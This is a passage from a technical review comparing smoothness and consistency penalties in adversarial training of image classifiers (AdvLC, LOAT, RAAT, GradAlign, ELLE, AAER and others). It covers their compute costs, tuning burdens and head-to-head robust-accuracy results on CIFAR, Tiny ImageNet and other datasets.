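$$\frac{\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)}{\ell(x+\delta^*)-\ell(x)}.$$

If PGD-50 finds the worst point, FGSM has an effectiveness of 1 on the plane and the bend but only one third on the twist. During adversarial training, curvature rose and the attack's effectiveness fell. When Li and Spratling trained a robust network for one epoch on deliberately weakened attacks, its curvature increased. They also intervened in the other direction and found that attacks were less effective on more curved networks. Curvature and weak attacks can therefore reinforce each other, much as they seem to in catastrophic overfitting, but more slowly.

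Their remedy, AdvLC, compares the logits on a clean image with those on its adversarial example:

$$\ell(x+\delta) + \lambda\sum_j w_j\,\big|z_j(x+\delta) - z_j(x)\big|.$$

The weight $w_j$ is 1 if the difference is among the 100 largest in the batch and 0 otherwise. With 100 images and ten classes, only the largest tenth of the differences count, so an image with stable outputs may receive no penalty. AdvLC is close to adversarial logit pairing, but it uses absolute differences and a cutoff.

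Li and Spratling compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, using PGD-10 training and a PreAct ResNet-18. KDSA softens the training labels with the outputs of two previously trained networks. The curvature column gives the summed magnitudes of the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues at the end of training, and the accuracies are measured under AutoAttack.

| Training | Best | Last | Fall (points) | Curvature |
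|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 46.50% | 40.42% | 6.1 | 0.117 |
| With CURE | 46.24% | 42.38% | 3.9 | 0.020 |
| With Tack and colleagues' penalty | 48.11% | 47.66% | 0.5 | 0.026 |
| With KDSA | 47.92% | 46.15% | 1.8 | 0.050 |
| With AdvLC | 48.73% | 45.11% | 3.6 | 0.033 |
| With KDSA and weight averaging | 49.58% | 49.26% | 0.3 | 0.042 |
| With AdvLC and weight averaging | 50.55% | 49.73% | 0.8 | 0.018 |

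AdvLC raises peak robust accuracy by 2.2 points, but more than half of the subsequent decline remains. Tack and colleagues' penalty peaks slightly lower than AdvLC but ends 2.6 points higher. AdvLC nearly stops the decline only when combined with weight averaging.

The cutoff seems to contribute little. In single-step training, AdvLC's best checkpoint reached 47.07%, compared with 47.00% for an ordinary squared distance between logits. The last checkpoints differed by one point, which is less than the squared distance's standard deviation of 2.1 points.

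### A penalty that reverses during training (LOAT)

Yin and Ruan (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, mainly want to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. For an image with label $y$, their method, LOAT, computes the variance of the probabilities of the wrong classes:

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne y}(p_k - \bar p)^2,$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean of those probabilities. Let $V_C$ be the average of $V$ over the clean images that the network classifies correctly and $V_M$ the average over those it misclassifies. LOAT adds $\tau(V_C - V_M)$ to the training loss in the first epoch and the opposite, $\tau(V_M - V_C)$, in the last 10 to 25 epochs. In between it adds nothing.

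This part of LOAT compares different classes on the same clean image, so it does not measure smoothness. A fuller version adds the squared distance between the probabilities on clean and adversarial images, first for misclassified images and later for correctly classified ones. This switch is based on a correlation in small fully connected networks, where a related logit measure rose with the loss of clean performance early in training and fell with it later.

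For a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, the variance penalty raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.94% to 46.50%, and the fuller version raised it to 45.30%. Yin and Ruan do not report best and last checkpoints separately, but their baseline's accuracy resembles that of an overfitted network. Tack and colleagues' PreAct ResNet-18, also trained with PGD-10, had 52.82% accuracy under PGD-20 at its best checkpoint and 45.04% at its last. LOAT's gain may therefore be much smaller than the gain from early stopping.

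Yin and Ruan's main AutoAttack results come from networks trained with a million extra synthetic images. In these networks, the fuller version improved clean accuracy by 0.3 to 2.3 points and changed robust accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.0 points. Some of the other figures call for caution. WideResNets trained with MART, a relative of TRADES, were more accurate under PGD-7 than under FGSM, which suggests gradient masking or an error in the evaluation.

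### Interpolating between augmentations (RAAT)

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, also start from two augmentations of an image. Call them $a$ and $b$, and their attacked versions $a'$ and $b'$. The method, RAAT, mixes the two attacked images and compares the network's output on the mixture with the same mixture of its outputs on the clean augmentations:

$$\text{JS}\Big(p\big((1-s)a' + s\,b'\big)\;\Big\|\;(1-s)\,p(a) + s\,p(b)\Big),$$

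where $s$ is a random number between 0 and 1. RAAT adds this term to the adversarial training loss for images that the network classifies correctly. It also cuts the perturbation budget to a tenth for images that an attack of that size can already fool.

A theorem in the paper presents the interpolation term as a penalty on derivatives of all orders. The proof lets the perturbation budget shrink to zero, so that $a' = a$ and $b' = b$, and replaces the JS divergence with a squared distance. Let $\Delta = b - a$, and let $D_k$ be the $k$-th derivative of an output along $\Delta$. Taylor expansions around $a$ give

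$$p(a+s\Delta) = p(a) + \sum_{k\ge1}\frac{s^k}{k!}D_k, \qquad (1-s)\,p(a)+s\,p(b) = p(a) + \sum_{k\ge1}\frac{s}{k!}D_k.$$

Subtracting the first from the second cancels the constant and the slope, leaving

$$\sum_{k\ge2}\frac{s-s^k}{k!}D_k.$$

Every coefficient is positive for $s$ between 0 and 1, so all derivatives from the second onwards contribute, although terms of opposite sign can cancel. "All orders" therefore excludes the first, and a plane incurs no penalty, however steep it is. The leading term, $\tfrac12 s(1-s)D_2$, has the same form as ELLE's interpolation error.

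The theorem has little bearing on adversarial robustness, because $\Delta$ is the difference between two augmentations, not an attack. It concerns the outputs along a line between, for example, an image and its mirror image. The expansion also assumes a smooth network, which rules out ReLUs. With a real budget, RAAT does penalise slope. If the output is the plane and both attacks raise $x_1$ by 0.1, the two sides of the comparison differ by 0.5 for every $s$, while the theorem's formula gives zero.

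Wang and colleagues retrained the other methods with crops and flips only. Average AutoAttack accuracies at the best checkpoint over three runs were:

| Dataset and network | PGD-10 | Tack and colleagues | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 46.74% | 47.72% | 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 50.96% | 50.83% | 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 25.02% | 25.39% | 25.65% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 17.07% | 17.60% | 17.88% |

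RAAT raises peak accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points over PGD-10 training, and part of that gain comes from the smaller perturbations. On the ResNet-18s, its lead over Tack and colleagues' penalty is about as large as the variation between runs. Without accuracies for the last checkpoint, it is unclear whether RAAT prevents the later fall in accuracy.

### Smoothness, augmentation or softer labels?

Li and Spratling's comparison suggests that smoothness does not fully explain how much a network overfits, though lower curvature may help. CURE gave a less curved loss than Tack and colleagues' penalty did, but its robustness fell by 3.9 points, compared with 0.5 for their penalty. KDSA had more than twice CURE's curvature, but its robustness fell by less than half as much.

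The AutoAugment ablation shows that varied augmentation alone can prevent most of the fall in robustness, but it is probably not necessary. Li and Spratling appear to have used only crops and flips when they retrained Tack and colleagues' method, and its robustness still hardly declined. They also set $\tau$ to 1, because the original value of 0.5 had made networks look more robust under PGD than they were. Augmentation seems to matter more for peak robustness. On a WideResNet, Tack and colleagues' penalty raised the best checkpoint's robustness by 2.8 points with AutoAugment, but Wang and colleagues found no gain when they reran it without AutoAugment.

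Softer labels are harder to separate from consistency. Suppose Zhang, Gao and colleagues had used a KL penalty instead of a squared distance. With $\bar p$ now standing for the teacher's probabilities on the clean image and $q$ for the network's on the adversarial example, the loss would be

$$-\log q_y + \lambda\,\text{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q) = -\sum_i (y_i + \lambda\bar p_i)\log q_i + \text{constant}.$$

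Apart from a factor of $1+\lambda$ and the constant, this is ordinary cross-entropy with the softened label $(y+\lambda\bar p)/(1+\lambda)$, so matching a fixed teacher is equivalent to softening the labels. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 and $\lambda = 1$, the label for that class becomes 0.85. KDSA's results suggest that this softening removes most of the fall even without an explicit smoothness penalty.

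Weight averaging further complicates the comparison. Wang and colleagues list 49.89% accuracy under AutoAttack for a PreAct ResNet-18 with only PGD training and weight averaging, 0.66 percentage points below the 50.55% that Li and Spratling got by combining averaging with AdvLC. The training recipes differ, but much of the combination's higher peak may come from averaging.

A useful control would replace the teacher's output for each image with its average output for that image's class. The labels would be about as soft but would contain no information about the individual image beyond its class. If this prevented robust overfitting equally well, soft labels would be enough, and agreement between versions of the same image would be unnecessary.

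## What each penalty costs to compute

Single-step training loses its speed advantage if a penalty makes it as slow as PGD training. The time a training step takes depends mainly on how many times it runs the network and whether it has to differentiate an input gradient. A penalty that needs careful tuning also requires extra training runs.

### Double backpropagation on a two-layer network

Take a small network with first-layer weights $W$, second-layer weights $w$ and a smooth activation function $\sigma$. The forward pass computes

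$$a = Wx, \qquad s = w^\top\sigma(a),$$

and then the loss $L(s)$. The backward pass starts from the slope of the loss, $e = L'(s)$, and works towards the pixels:

$$u = e\,w\odot\sigma'(a), \qquad g = W^\top u.$$

Here $u$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $a$, and $g$ is the input gradient. Ordinary training uses $u$ to compute the first layer's weight gradient, $ux^\top$, and can then discard $u$ without computing $g$.

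IGR adds $\|g\|_2^2$ to the loss, and $g$ depends on the weights of both layers. With $v = Wg$, the derivative of the penalty with respect to the first layer is

$$\nabla_W\|g\|_2^2 = 2\,u g^\top + 2\,b x^\top, \qquad b = w\odot\big(e\,\sigma''(a)\odot v + k\,\sigma'(a)\big), \qquad k = L''(s)\,v^\top\big(w\odot\sigma'(a)\big).$$

The first term arises because the backward pass uses $W$, and the second because the forward pass does. The formula contains second derivatives of both the activation function and the loss. For a ReLU, $\sigma''$ is zero almost everywhere, which leaves only the term with $k$.

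Memory use rises because the formula contains $u$ and $g$, so the software has to store the intermediate results of the backward pass as well as those of the forward pass. This can roughly double the storage in a deep network. Computation time rises because the calculation needs two more passes through the network. The pass that computes $v$ carries derivatives from the pixels towards the loss, and the pass that computes $b$ carries them back.

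GradAlign backpropagates through two input gradients per image, which takes extra memory. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had to reduce the batch size from 224 to 180 images in one stage of training and from 128 to 100 in another, even on graphics cards with 32 GB of memory.

### Replacing derivatives with differences

Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference version of input gradient regularisation computes the gradient's direction in a backward pass and then holds it fixed. The penalty then contains two loss values and no gradient, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate it. They found this method about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

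Replacing a derivative with a finite difference removes one round of differentiation. Training with an exact curvature penalty would require differentiating the loss twice with respect to the pixels and once more with respect to the weights. CURE replaces one pixel derivative with a difference between two gradients, but it still needs double backpropagation because those gradients must be differentiated with respect to the weights. ELLE's penalty contains only loss values, so it avoids double backpropagation.

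Finite differences also magnify rounding errors. Half-precision arithmetic, which many fast training recipes use, can introduce an error of about 0.0005 in a loss between 1 and 2. With Finlay and Oberman's step of $h = 0.01$, two such errors could shift the estimated gradient length by 0.1, so computing the losses in single precision is safer.

### Passes per training step

The number of passes understates the computation in double backpropagation, so the table below also estimates the arithmetic. A forward pass multiplies by every weight matrix once, which counts as one unit. Backpropagating to the pixels takes another unit, and computing the weight gradients takes a third. A standard training step therefore takes 3 units, an FGSM step 5 and a PGD-10 step 23. Exact IGR takes 6: 2 for the forward pass and the input gradient, then 2 for each of two further passes through the network, which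 also produce weight gradients. The second of these also serves as the backward pass for the classification loss.

The counts follow from the published losses, assuming the code reuses results wherever it can. Values in the work column are divided by 3 so that standard training equals 1.

| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes | Second derivatives | Work | What can run in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
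| Standard | 1 | 1 | No | 1.0 | Nothing |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 | No | 1.7 | Nothing |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 11 | No | 7.7 | Nothing |
| IGR, exact | 1 | 2 | Yes | 2.0 | Nothing |
| IGR, finite difference | 2 | 3 | No | 2.3 | The final backward passes |
| CURE | 2 | 4 | Yes | 4.0 | The final backward passes |
| LLR, 2-step search | 4 | 5 | Yes | 4.3 | The final backward passes |
| ELLE | 5 | 5 | No | 4.7 | The three penalty points |
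| GradAlign | 3 | 5 | Yes | 5.0 | The two input gradients |
| LogitAlign | 4 | 4 | No | 3.3 | The clean and noisy copies |
| GAT and NuAT | 3 | 3 | No | 2.7 | The clean image and the attack's starting point |
| TRADES, 10-step attack | 12 | 12 | No | 8.7 | The final backward passes |

Two passes can run in parallel if neither depends on the other's result, as when Niu and colleagues put LogitAlign's clean and noisy images into one batch. This can save time if the graphics card has spare capacity and enough memory, but it doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. The steps of a PGD attack must run one after another because each starts where the last one ended.

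LLR needs more computation when its search takes more steps. Going from two steps to ten raises the work from 4.3 to 9.7, which is more than PGD-10 training needs. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's description of LLR as needing computation comparable to PGD training. By the same count, 30-step adversarial training needs 4.8 times as much work as two-step LLR, close to the fivefold speed-up that Qin and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

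ELLE needs almost as much arithmetic as GradAlign, so any large saving must come from avoiding second derivatives. TRADES needs only about 13% more computation than PGD-10 training, because the attack accounts for most of the computation in both.

N-FGSM, NoiseAug and SORA, the adaptive method of Teymourian and colleagues, add no passes to single-step training.

### Measured times

Finlay and Oberman trained CIFAR-10 networks on a GTX 1080 Ti. Standard training took 2.06 hours, training with the finite-difference penalty took about 5.2 hours, and PGD-7 training took between 10.8 and 12.1 hours. Niu and colleagues used a TITAN RTX and report times relative to standard training. The table compares both sets of measurements with the estimated work.

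| Graphics card | Training | Measured time | Estimated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | IGR, finite difference | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | PGD-7 | 5.3–5.9 | 5.7 |
| TITAN RTX | FGSM | about 2 | 1.7 |
| TITAN RTX | LogitAlign | about 4 | 3.3 |
| TITAN RTX | GradAlign | about 8 | 5.0 |
| TITAN RTX | PGD-10 | about 11 | 7.7 |

The LogitAlign figure comes from Niu and colleagues' statement that the method takes around half as long as GradAlign. Their figures for FGSM and PGD-10 are what one would expect if the attack code also computed weight gradients and discarded them. Each attack step would then take as long as a standard training step, so FGSM would take exactly 2 times as long as standard training and PGD-10 exactly 11 times. The same unneeded computation would raise GradAlign's estimate only to 5.7, well below the measured 8.

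Double backpropagation thus seems to be slower than its arithmetic suggests. Finlay and Oberman also found exact IGR considerably slower than the finite-difference version on CIFAR-10, although by the count it should take slightly less compute. The likely reasons are the extra memory traffic and less optimised library routines for second derivatives.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign took about 3 times as long as FGSM training on a V100, compared with 4 times in Niu and colleagues' table. The count gives exactly 3. Hardware and software may explain why the two measurements differ. By either measurement, GradAlign loses much of the time that single-step training saves.

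On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman's penalty raised training time on four graphics cards from 20.3 hours to between 32.6 and 33.9. This is an increase of 61% to 67%, although they describe it as 50%. The relative increase is much smaller than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because part of the training time is spent loading and preparing the larger images, which the penalty doesn't slow down.

Teymourian and colleagues compared training time and memory use for a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on PathMNIST for 30 epochs on an RTX 4090. They report that SORA added minimal overhead and that ELLE needed substantially more time or memory. This is plausible because ELLE has to store the activations from forward passes on four images for every training image, or recompute them.

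### Tuning

A penalty's weight can vary widely with the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used these weights:

| Penalty added to FGSM training | 1/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 0.03 | 0.2 | 2 |
| CURE | – | 700 | 20,000 |
| Squared gradient norm | – | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Choosing the CURE and gradient-norm weights took a grid search, which means training a network for each candidate value. GradAlign needed searches at only two perturbation budgets, and its weights for the other budgets were interpolated. On SVHN, the GradAlign weight ranged from 1.66 at 1/255 to 4 at 16/255, a much narrower range than on CIFAR-10.

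Even a short search for the penalty weight can cancel GradAlign's time saving over PGD-10. By Niu and colleagues' timings, a GradAlign run takes about 8 units of standard training time and a PGD-10 run takes about 11. Trying just two GradAlign weights therefore takes about 16 units, more than training once with PGD-10. The five weights that Teymourian and colleagues tried on PathMNIST would take about 40 units, enough for three PGD-10 runs. With a method as fast as FGSM, five runs fit within the time of one PGD-10 run.

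This comparison is somewhat unfair to the penalties, because PGD training also has settings to tune and a good penalty weight can be reused in later runs. But a weight often fails to transfer. Teymourian and colleagues lowered NuAT's weight from 4 to 1 on datasets with more than about ten classes because training collapsed at the higher value. They argue that such tuning is a hidden overhead of fast adversarial training. They used the same SORA settings for every dataset and architecture.

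### Training without input gradients

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, from August 2026, uses neither an attack nor an input gradient. At each ReLU layer, the method subtracts the values before the activation from the values after it, then passes the difference through the remaining layers with their activations switched off to get a direction in logit space. The penalty discourages predictions from changing when the logits move along any of these directions. Training needs extra partial forward passes but only one ordinary backward pass.

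On an RTX 3090 with batches of 30 images, an epoch took 12.7 seconds. The time for PGD training with $K$ steps was close to

$$T(K) \approx 5.4 + 2.65K \text{ seconds},$$

so the method costs as much as about 2.8 PGD steps. It was 8.7 times faster than 40-step training and 2.5 times faster than 10-step training. Single-step training was faster still, at 7.8 seconds.

These timings come from a very small test on MNIST, using a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The method matched the robustness of 40-step training only for perturbations with a Euclidean norm up to 1.2% of the image's norm.

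The compute required would probably grow with depth. If all $L$ layers require the same compute, the partial passes add up to $(L-1)/2$ full forward passes, or 8.5 for an 18-layer network. The paper suggests accumulating the differences in a single sweep through the layers, but adding them together would lose the separate directions that the penalty needs. A trainer could still process the differences in parallel.

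Tuning the method also takes extra compute. The final network had the highest validation accuracy of 25 trained from different random initialisations. Training all 25 takes nearly three times as long as one run of 40-step training with the same number of epochs, so the method is faster only if a single run is good enough or PGD training needs a similar selection.

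## Which penalties raise robust accuracy in direct comparisons

A penalty can raise measured robustness by stopping a collapse that would have left the network with almost no robustness, which often adds 20 to 50 points. It can also make a network that would not have collapsed more robust, usually by a point or two. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that every method they compared did about equally well on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 6/255, where even plain FGSM training does not collapse. Comparing figures from separate papers cannot reveal gains of a point or two, because the training recipe alone can shift a result by several points. A few studies avoid this problem by running several methods under one protocol.

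### Three penalties added to the same FGSM training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion added IGR, CURE and GradAlign in turn to FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and tuned the weight of each. They measured robust accuracy under PGD-50-10. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs without early stopping.

| Penalty | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
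| None | 85.16 ± 1.3% | 0.02 ± 0.04% | 73.76 ± 7.4% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| IGR | 77.47 ± 0.14% | 46.69 ± 1.27% | 56.44 ± 2.22% | 13.64 ± 11.2% |
| CURE | 80.20 ± 0.29% | 47.25 ± 0.21% | 62.39 ± 0.42% | 25.38 ± 0.29% |
| GradAlign | 81.00 ± 0.37% | 47.58 ± 0.24% | 58.46 ± 0.22% | 28.88 ± 0.70% |

At 8/255, all three penalties prevent the collapse and reach similar robust accuracy. GradAlign leads IGR by 0.9 points, less than the standard deviation of the IGR runs. It leads CURE by 0.33 points, which is slightly more than the spread of either method but only about three of the 1,000 test images.

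The spread between runs also understates the uncertainty. If each run used a new sample of 1,000 images, the expected spread would be 1.6 points. The spread for CURE and GradAlign is far smaller, so the runs probably shared the same images, and a different 1,000 could reverse a gap of three images. The difference in clean accuracy is much clearer, with IGR 3.5 points below GradAlign at about the same robustness.

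At 16/255, GradAlign leads CURE by 3.5 points in robust accuracy, five times the larger of the two standard deviations. However, CURE has 3.9 points more clean accuracy, so the gap may partly reflect a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. A heavier CURE penalty presumably did not help, since the grid search would have found it, but the comparison reports only the best weight for each method.

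Probably none of the five IGR runs scored close to their average of 13.64%. That average is consistent with three runs at about 23% and two at zero, which would give a standard deviation of 11.1 points. If so, about 9 of the 15 points by which IGR trails GradAlign come from the collapsed runs, and the other 6 come from lower robustness in the remaining runs.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion think GradAlign does better than CURE because it ignores the length of the gradient. This is plausible, because the difference isn't explained by where each method takes its second gradient. CURE takes it at the FGSM point, and GradAlign works about as well there as at its usual point.

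The ranking at 16/255 still needs to be tested with a stronger attack. AutoAttack lowered GradAlign's accuracy by 8 points at that budget, and there is no matching figure for CURE, so the 3.5-point lead could shrink or grow considerably.

### GradAlign against plain noise

Niu and colleagues retrained GradAlign alongside NoiseAug, which adds noise to the training images and has no penalty. Both methods used FGSM, except in one row where they used PGD-2. Accuracies under AutoAttack were:

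| Setting | GradAlign | NoiseAug | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.76 ± 0.43% | 44.48 ± 0.44% | 47.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, WideResNet | 46.15 ± 0.30% | 47.24 ± 0.27% | 51.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 18.56 ± 0.34% | 21.24 ± 0.38% | 25.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255, with PGD-2 | 21.96 ± 0.27% | 23.02 ± 0.51% | 25.48% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.52 ± 0.53% | 41.54 ± 0.36% | – |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 19.64 ± 0.67% | 23.04 ± 0.53% | 30.36% |

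NoiseAug has the highest robust accuracy in every row, but its lead on CIFAR-10 depends on whose GradAlign results it is compared with. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had measured 44.54% for GradAlign at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255, using the same penalty weights. Against those figures, NoiseAug is level at 8/255 and leads by 0.7 points, rather than 2.7, at 16/255.

GradAlign seems to have trained less well in the rerun. Differences in the evaluation probably do not explain the weaker result, because the two groups' results for FGSM-RS under AutoAttack at 8/255 agree to within 0.1 points, and their results for PGD-10 training under PGD-50-10 agree to within 0.6 points at both budgets.

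Niu and colleagues write that they reran GradAlign on the full test set because its original evaluation used only a subset, but their own results seem to come from 1,000 images. All 36 nonzero averages in their main CIFAR-10 table end in an even digit. Averages over five runs on 1,000 images must do so, because one image in one run changes the average by exactly 0.02 points. With 10,000 images, about half the averages would end in an odd digit. If the evaluation did use 1,000 images, the 0.7-point lead at 8/255 is a difference of seven images.

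The choice of noise level has a similar effect. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, noise of one to four times the budget gave robust accuracy between 43.46% and 44.60%, a wider range than the gap between NoiseAug and GradAlign.

The SVHN table mistakenly lists the same results for PGD-10 training at 8/255 and 12/255, including 38.28% under PGD-50-10. That figure belongs to 12/255, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 38.32%; at 8/255 they measured 52.08%. NoiseAug's 44.54% under the same attack is well below 52.08%, but the error makes both single-step methods look more robust than ten-step training at 8/255. The table above therefore leaves the cell for PGD-10 training at 8/255 empty.

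These results give no reason to prefer gradient alignment to noise. They also do not show that noise is much better, at least on CIFAR-10.

### Twenty-one methods under one recipe

The broadest comparison so far is Pan and Yao's benchmark, which covers 21 methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at 8/255. On each dataset, they used the same network and training recipe for every method and kept each method's best checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images.

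N-FGSM is a useful baseline because it has no penalty and stayed stable on all three datasets, so a penalty that beats it does more than prevent collapse. The first row below gives N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other rows give each method's difference from it in percentage points. The PGD row is for training with averaged weights, which the single-step methods also used.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
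|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | +0.22 | +0.51 | −0.92 |
| ELLE | −15.31 | −3.65 | +0.02 |
| GAT | +1.38 | −2.80 | −7.46 |
| NuAT | +2.33 | −10.45 | −8.59 |
| FGSM-PGI | +2.12 | +1.43 | +0.76 |
| PGD training | +2.72 | +2.04 | +0.98 |

GradAlign gives no clear gain over noise on any dataset. Its leads on the two CIFAR datasets are about as large as the variation between runs. On Tiny ImageNet it is reliably worse than noise, and it takes longer to train than PGD.

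ELLE's large deficit on CIFAR-10 comes from a single run. The standard deviation was 25.27 points, so if two of the three runs were alike, they must have scored about 47% and the third about 3%. The two higher-scoring runs were therefore close to N-FGSM and GradAlign.

The same calculation shows why the failed run passed validation. Its accuracy under PGD-10 comes out at about 47%, compared with about 53% for the two good runs. The checkpoints were selected using a ten-step attack, and the difference between good and failed runs is barely visible at ten steps.

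Penalties that match clean and adversarial outputs do better on CIFAR-10. GAT, NuAT and FGSM-PGI all have higher robust accuracy than N-FGSM, by more than the spread between runs. GAT also has higher clean accuracy, at 85.10% compared with 78.59% for N-FGSM. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that a smoothness penalty can improve a network that would not have collapsed without it.

GAT and NuAT fall behind on the harder datasets, apparently for opposite reasons. On Tiny ImageNet, GAT has 57.33% clean accuracy and 11.33% robust accuracy, which is consistent with too weak a penalty. NuAT has only 26.63% clean accuracy, which suggests too strong a penalty. Pan and Yao standardised the training recipe, but they do not describe a search for each penalty's weight on each dataset. The rankings on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet may therefore reflect whether the weights transferred between datasets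 more than the quality of the penalties.

FGSM-PGI is the only one of these five methods that beats N-FGSM on all three datasets. Its penalty may not account for the whole improvement, because the method also starts each attack from a saved perturbation. The benchmark has no run with the saved perturbations but without the penalty.

### A penalty switched on and off

AAER allows a cleaner test. Lin, Yu and Liu designed this penalty around abnormal adversarial examples, whose loss falls when the attack should have raised it. Suppose a batch of $m$ images produces $n$ abnormal examples. As Teymourian and colleagues set it up, the penalty is

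$$\frac{n}{m}\Big(1.5\,A + 0.15\,\max(D_{\text{abnormal}} - D_{\text{normal}},\, 0)\Big).$$

Here $A$ is the average fall in the loss of the abnormal examples during the attack step. $D$ is the average squared change in the logits during that step, computed separately for abnormal and normal examples. The penalty is zero for a batch without abnormal examples.

The version called N-AAER adds this term to N-FGSM, so N-FGSM is the same method with the penalty switched off. The results come from three sources, all under AutoAttack at 8/255:

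| Source | Dataset | N-FGSM | With AAER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Yao | CIFAR-10 | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 47.38 ± 0.18% |
| Pan and Yao | CIFAR-100 | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 22.74 ± 1.17% |
| Pan | Tiny ImageNet | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 8.74 ± 11.65% |
| Teymourian and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 15.52% | 17.18% |
| Teymourian and colleagues | PathMNIST | 1.90% | 1.89% |

The penalty made no clear difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. N-FGSM was stable on Tiny ImageNet, but the large spread in results with the penalty implies that at least one of those runs failed. The only clear gain was 1.7 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

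The PathMNIST result counts most against AAER. N-FGSM loses almost all its robustness on this dataset, so a penalty meant to prevent collapse should have helped. Adding AAER raised clean accuracy from 74.86% to 81.43%, but robust accuracy stayed below 2%.

### Fixed weights and tuned weights

Teymourian and colleagues deliberately did not tune the methods they compared with SORA. They used one published setting for each method on nearly every dataset and architecture. This is a fair test for someone who can do only one training run, but it is less informative about how much robustness a penalty can provide when tuned.

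For example, ELLE's weight was 1,000, a value at which it had already collapsed on CIFAR-10 in its designers' experiments, and GradAlign's weight was far below what SVHN had needed. Poor results with these settings show that the weights do not transfer, which is a weakness, but the penalties might still work with other weights.

SORA, which has no smoothness penalty, has a convincing advantage, though, on the datasets where the penalties perform poorly. It reached 35.54% under AutoAttack on PathMNIST and 18.56% on ImageNet-100, where it beat N-AAER by 1.4 points and had 9 points more clean accuracy.

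The main comparison in the same study divides each method's accuracy by the best accuracy in that setting, which makes small differences look large when every method does badly. On ImageNet-100, N-FGSM is 3 points below the best accuracy and gets a relative score of 0.84. If the best accuracy were 45%, the same gap would give 0.93.

### How much of Pan's result comes from matching outputs?

Pan later adopted the benchmark's protocol and reported the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any fast method on all three datasets. Pan's method combines the nuclear-norm and squared-distance penalties with weight resets. LIET, the strongest earlier fast method on the two harder datasets, is designed to prevent collapse by removing label information during training.

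| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
| Pan's method | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 27.15 ± 0.04% | 20.47 ± 0.11% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

Pan's method fits labels only on clean images, so removing both consistency terms would leave ordinary training and eliminate nearly all the robustness. N-FGSM, which fits labels on perturbed images, is a more useful comparison. Pan's method is 2.7 points better than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points better on CIFAR-100, but the two methods also construct their attacks differently, so these gains cannot be attributed to the consistency terms alone.

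On CIFAR-10, the resets raise average robust accuracy by about 21 points, solely by preventing collapse. Without resets, two of four runs collapsed and the average was 29.1%. The two that survived averaged 50.67%, slightly above the 50.45% average with resets. The robustness of runs that don't collapse therefore comes from the rest of the training, which on CIFAR-10 includes a small extra term on the wrong-class logits and, on alternate steps, a nuclear norm in the attack. Pan does not report how much either contributes.

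On CIFAR-100 no run in the main results needed a reset, so the whole result depends on the penalties and their weights. Let $\gamma$ be the weight on the nuclear norm and $m$ the weight on the squared distance. Starting from $\gamma = 1$ and $m = 2.5$, robust accuracy rose as follows:

| Weights | Runs | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 1$, $m = 2.5$ | 4 | 26.10% |
| $\gamma = 1$, $m = 4.5$ | 4 | 26.57% |
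| $\gamma = 1.25$, $m = 4.5$ | 4 | 27.15% |

The first two settings are less robust than LIET, the second only slightly, so the lead on CIFAR-100 appeared only after the last adjustment. Pan lists AutoAttack accuracies on test images for each setting and describes no separate validation step for choosing the weights. The figures for rival methods, including LIET, come straight from the benchmark without further tuning. Chance probably does not explain the final figure, since the four runs fell between 27.13% and 27.20%, but tuning could easily produce a half-point lead.

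Pan also describes the response to $\gamma$ as an inverted U. The results fit that shape at higher values, falling from 27.12% at 1.5 to 25.45% at 2 and 11.20% at 4. But a run at 0.5 doesn't fit, because it scored 22.44%, well below the 25.7% average of three runs without the nuclear norm. That run may have been unlucky, or training may be unstable when the penalty is present but too weak.

To check that the improvement was not specific to AutoAttack, Pan compared which of 500 validation images each network classified correctly under attack. Largely the same images were hard for the healthy networks, and Pan's networks fitted this pattern. This is some evidence against gradient masking, but the sample is too small to confirm the improvement, because a lead of half a percentage point is only two or three images out of 500.

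### What the protocols can and cannot resolve

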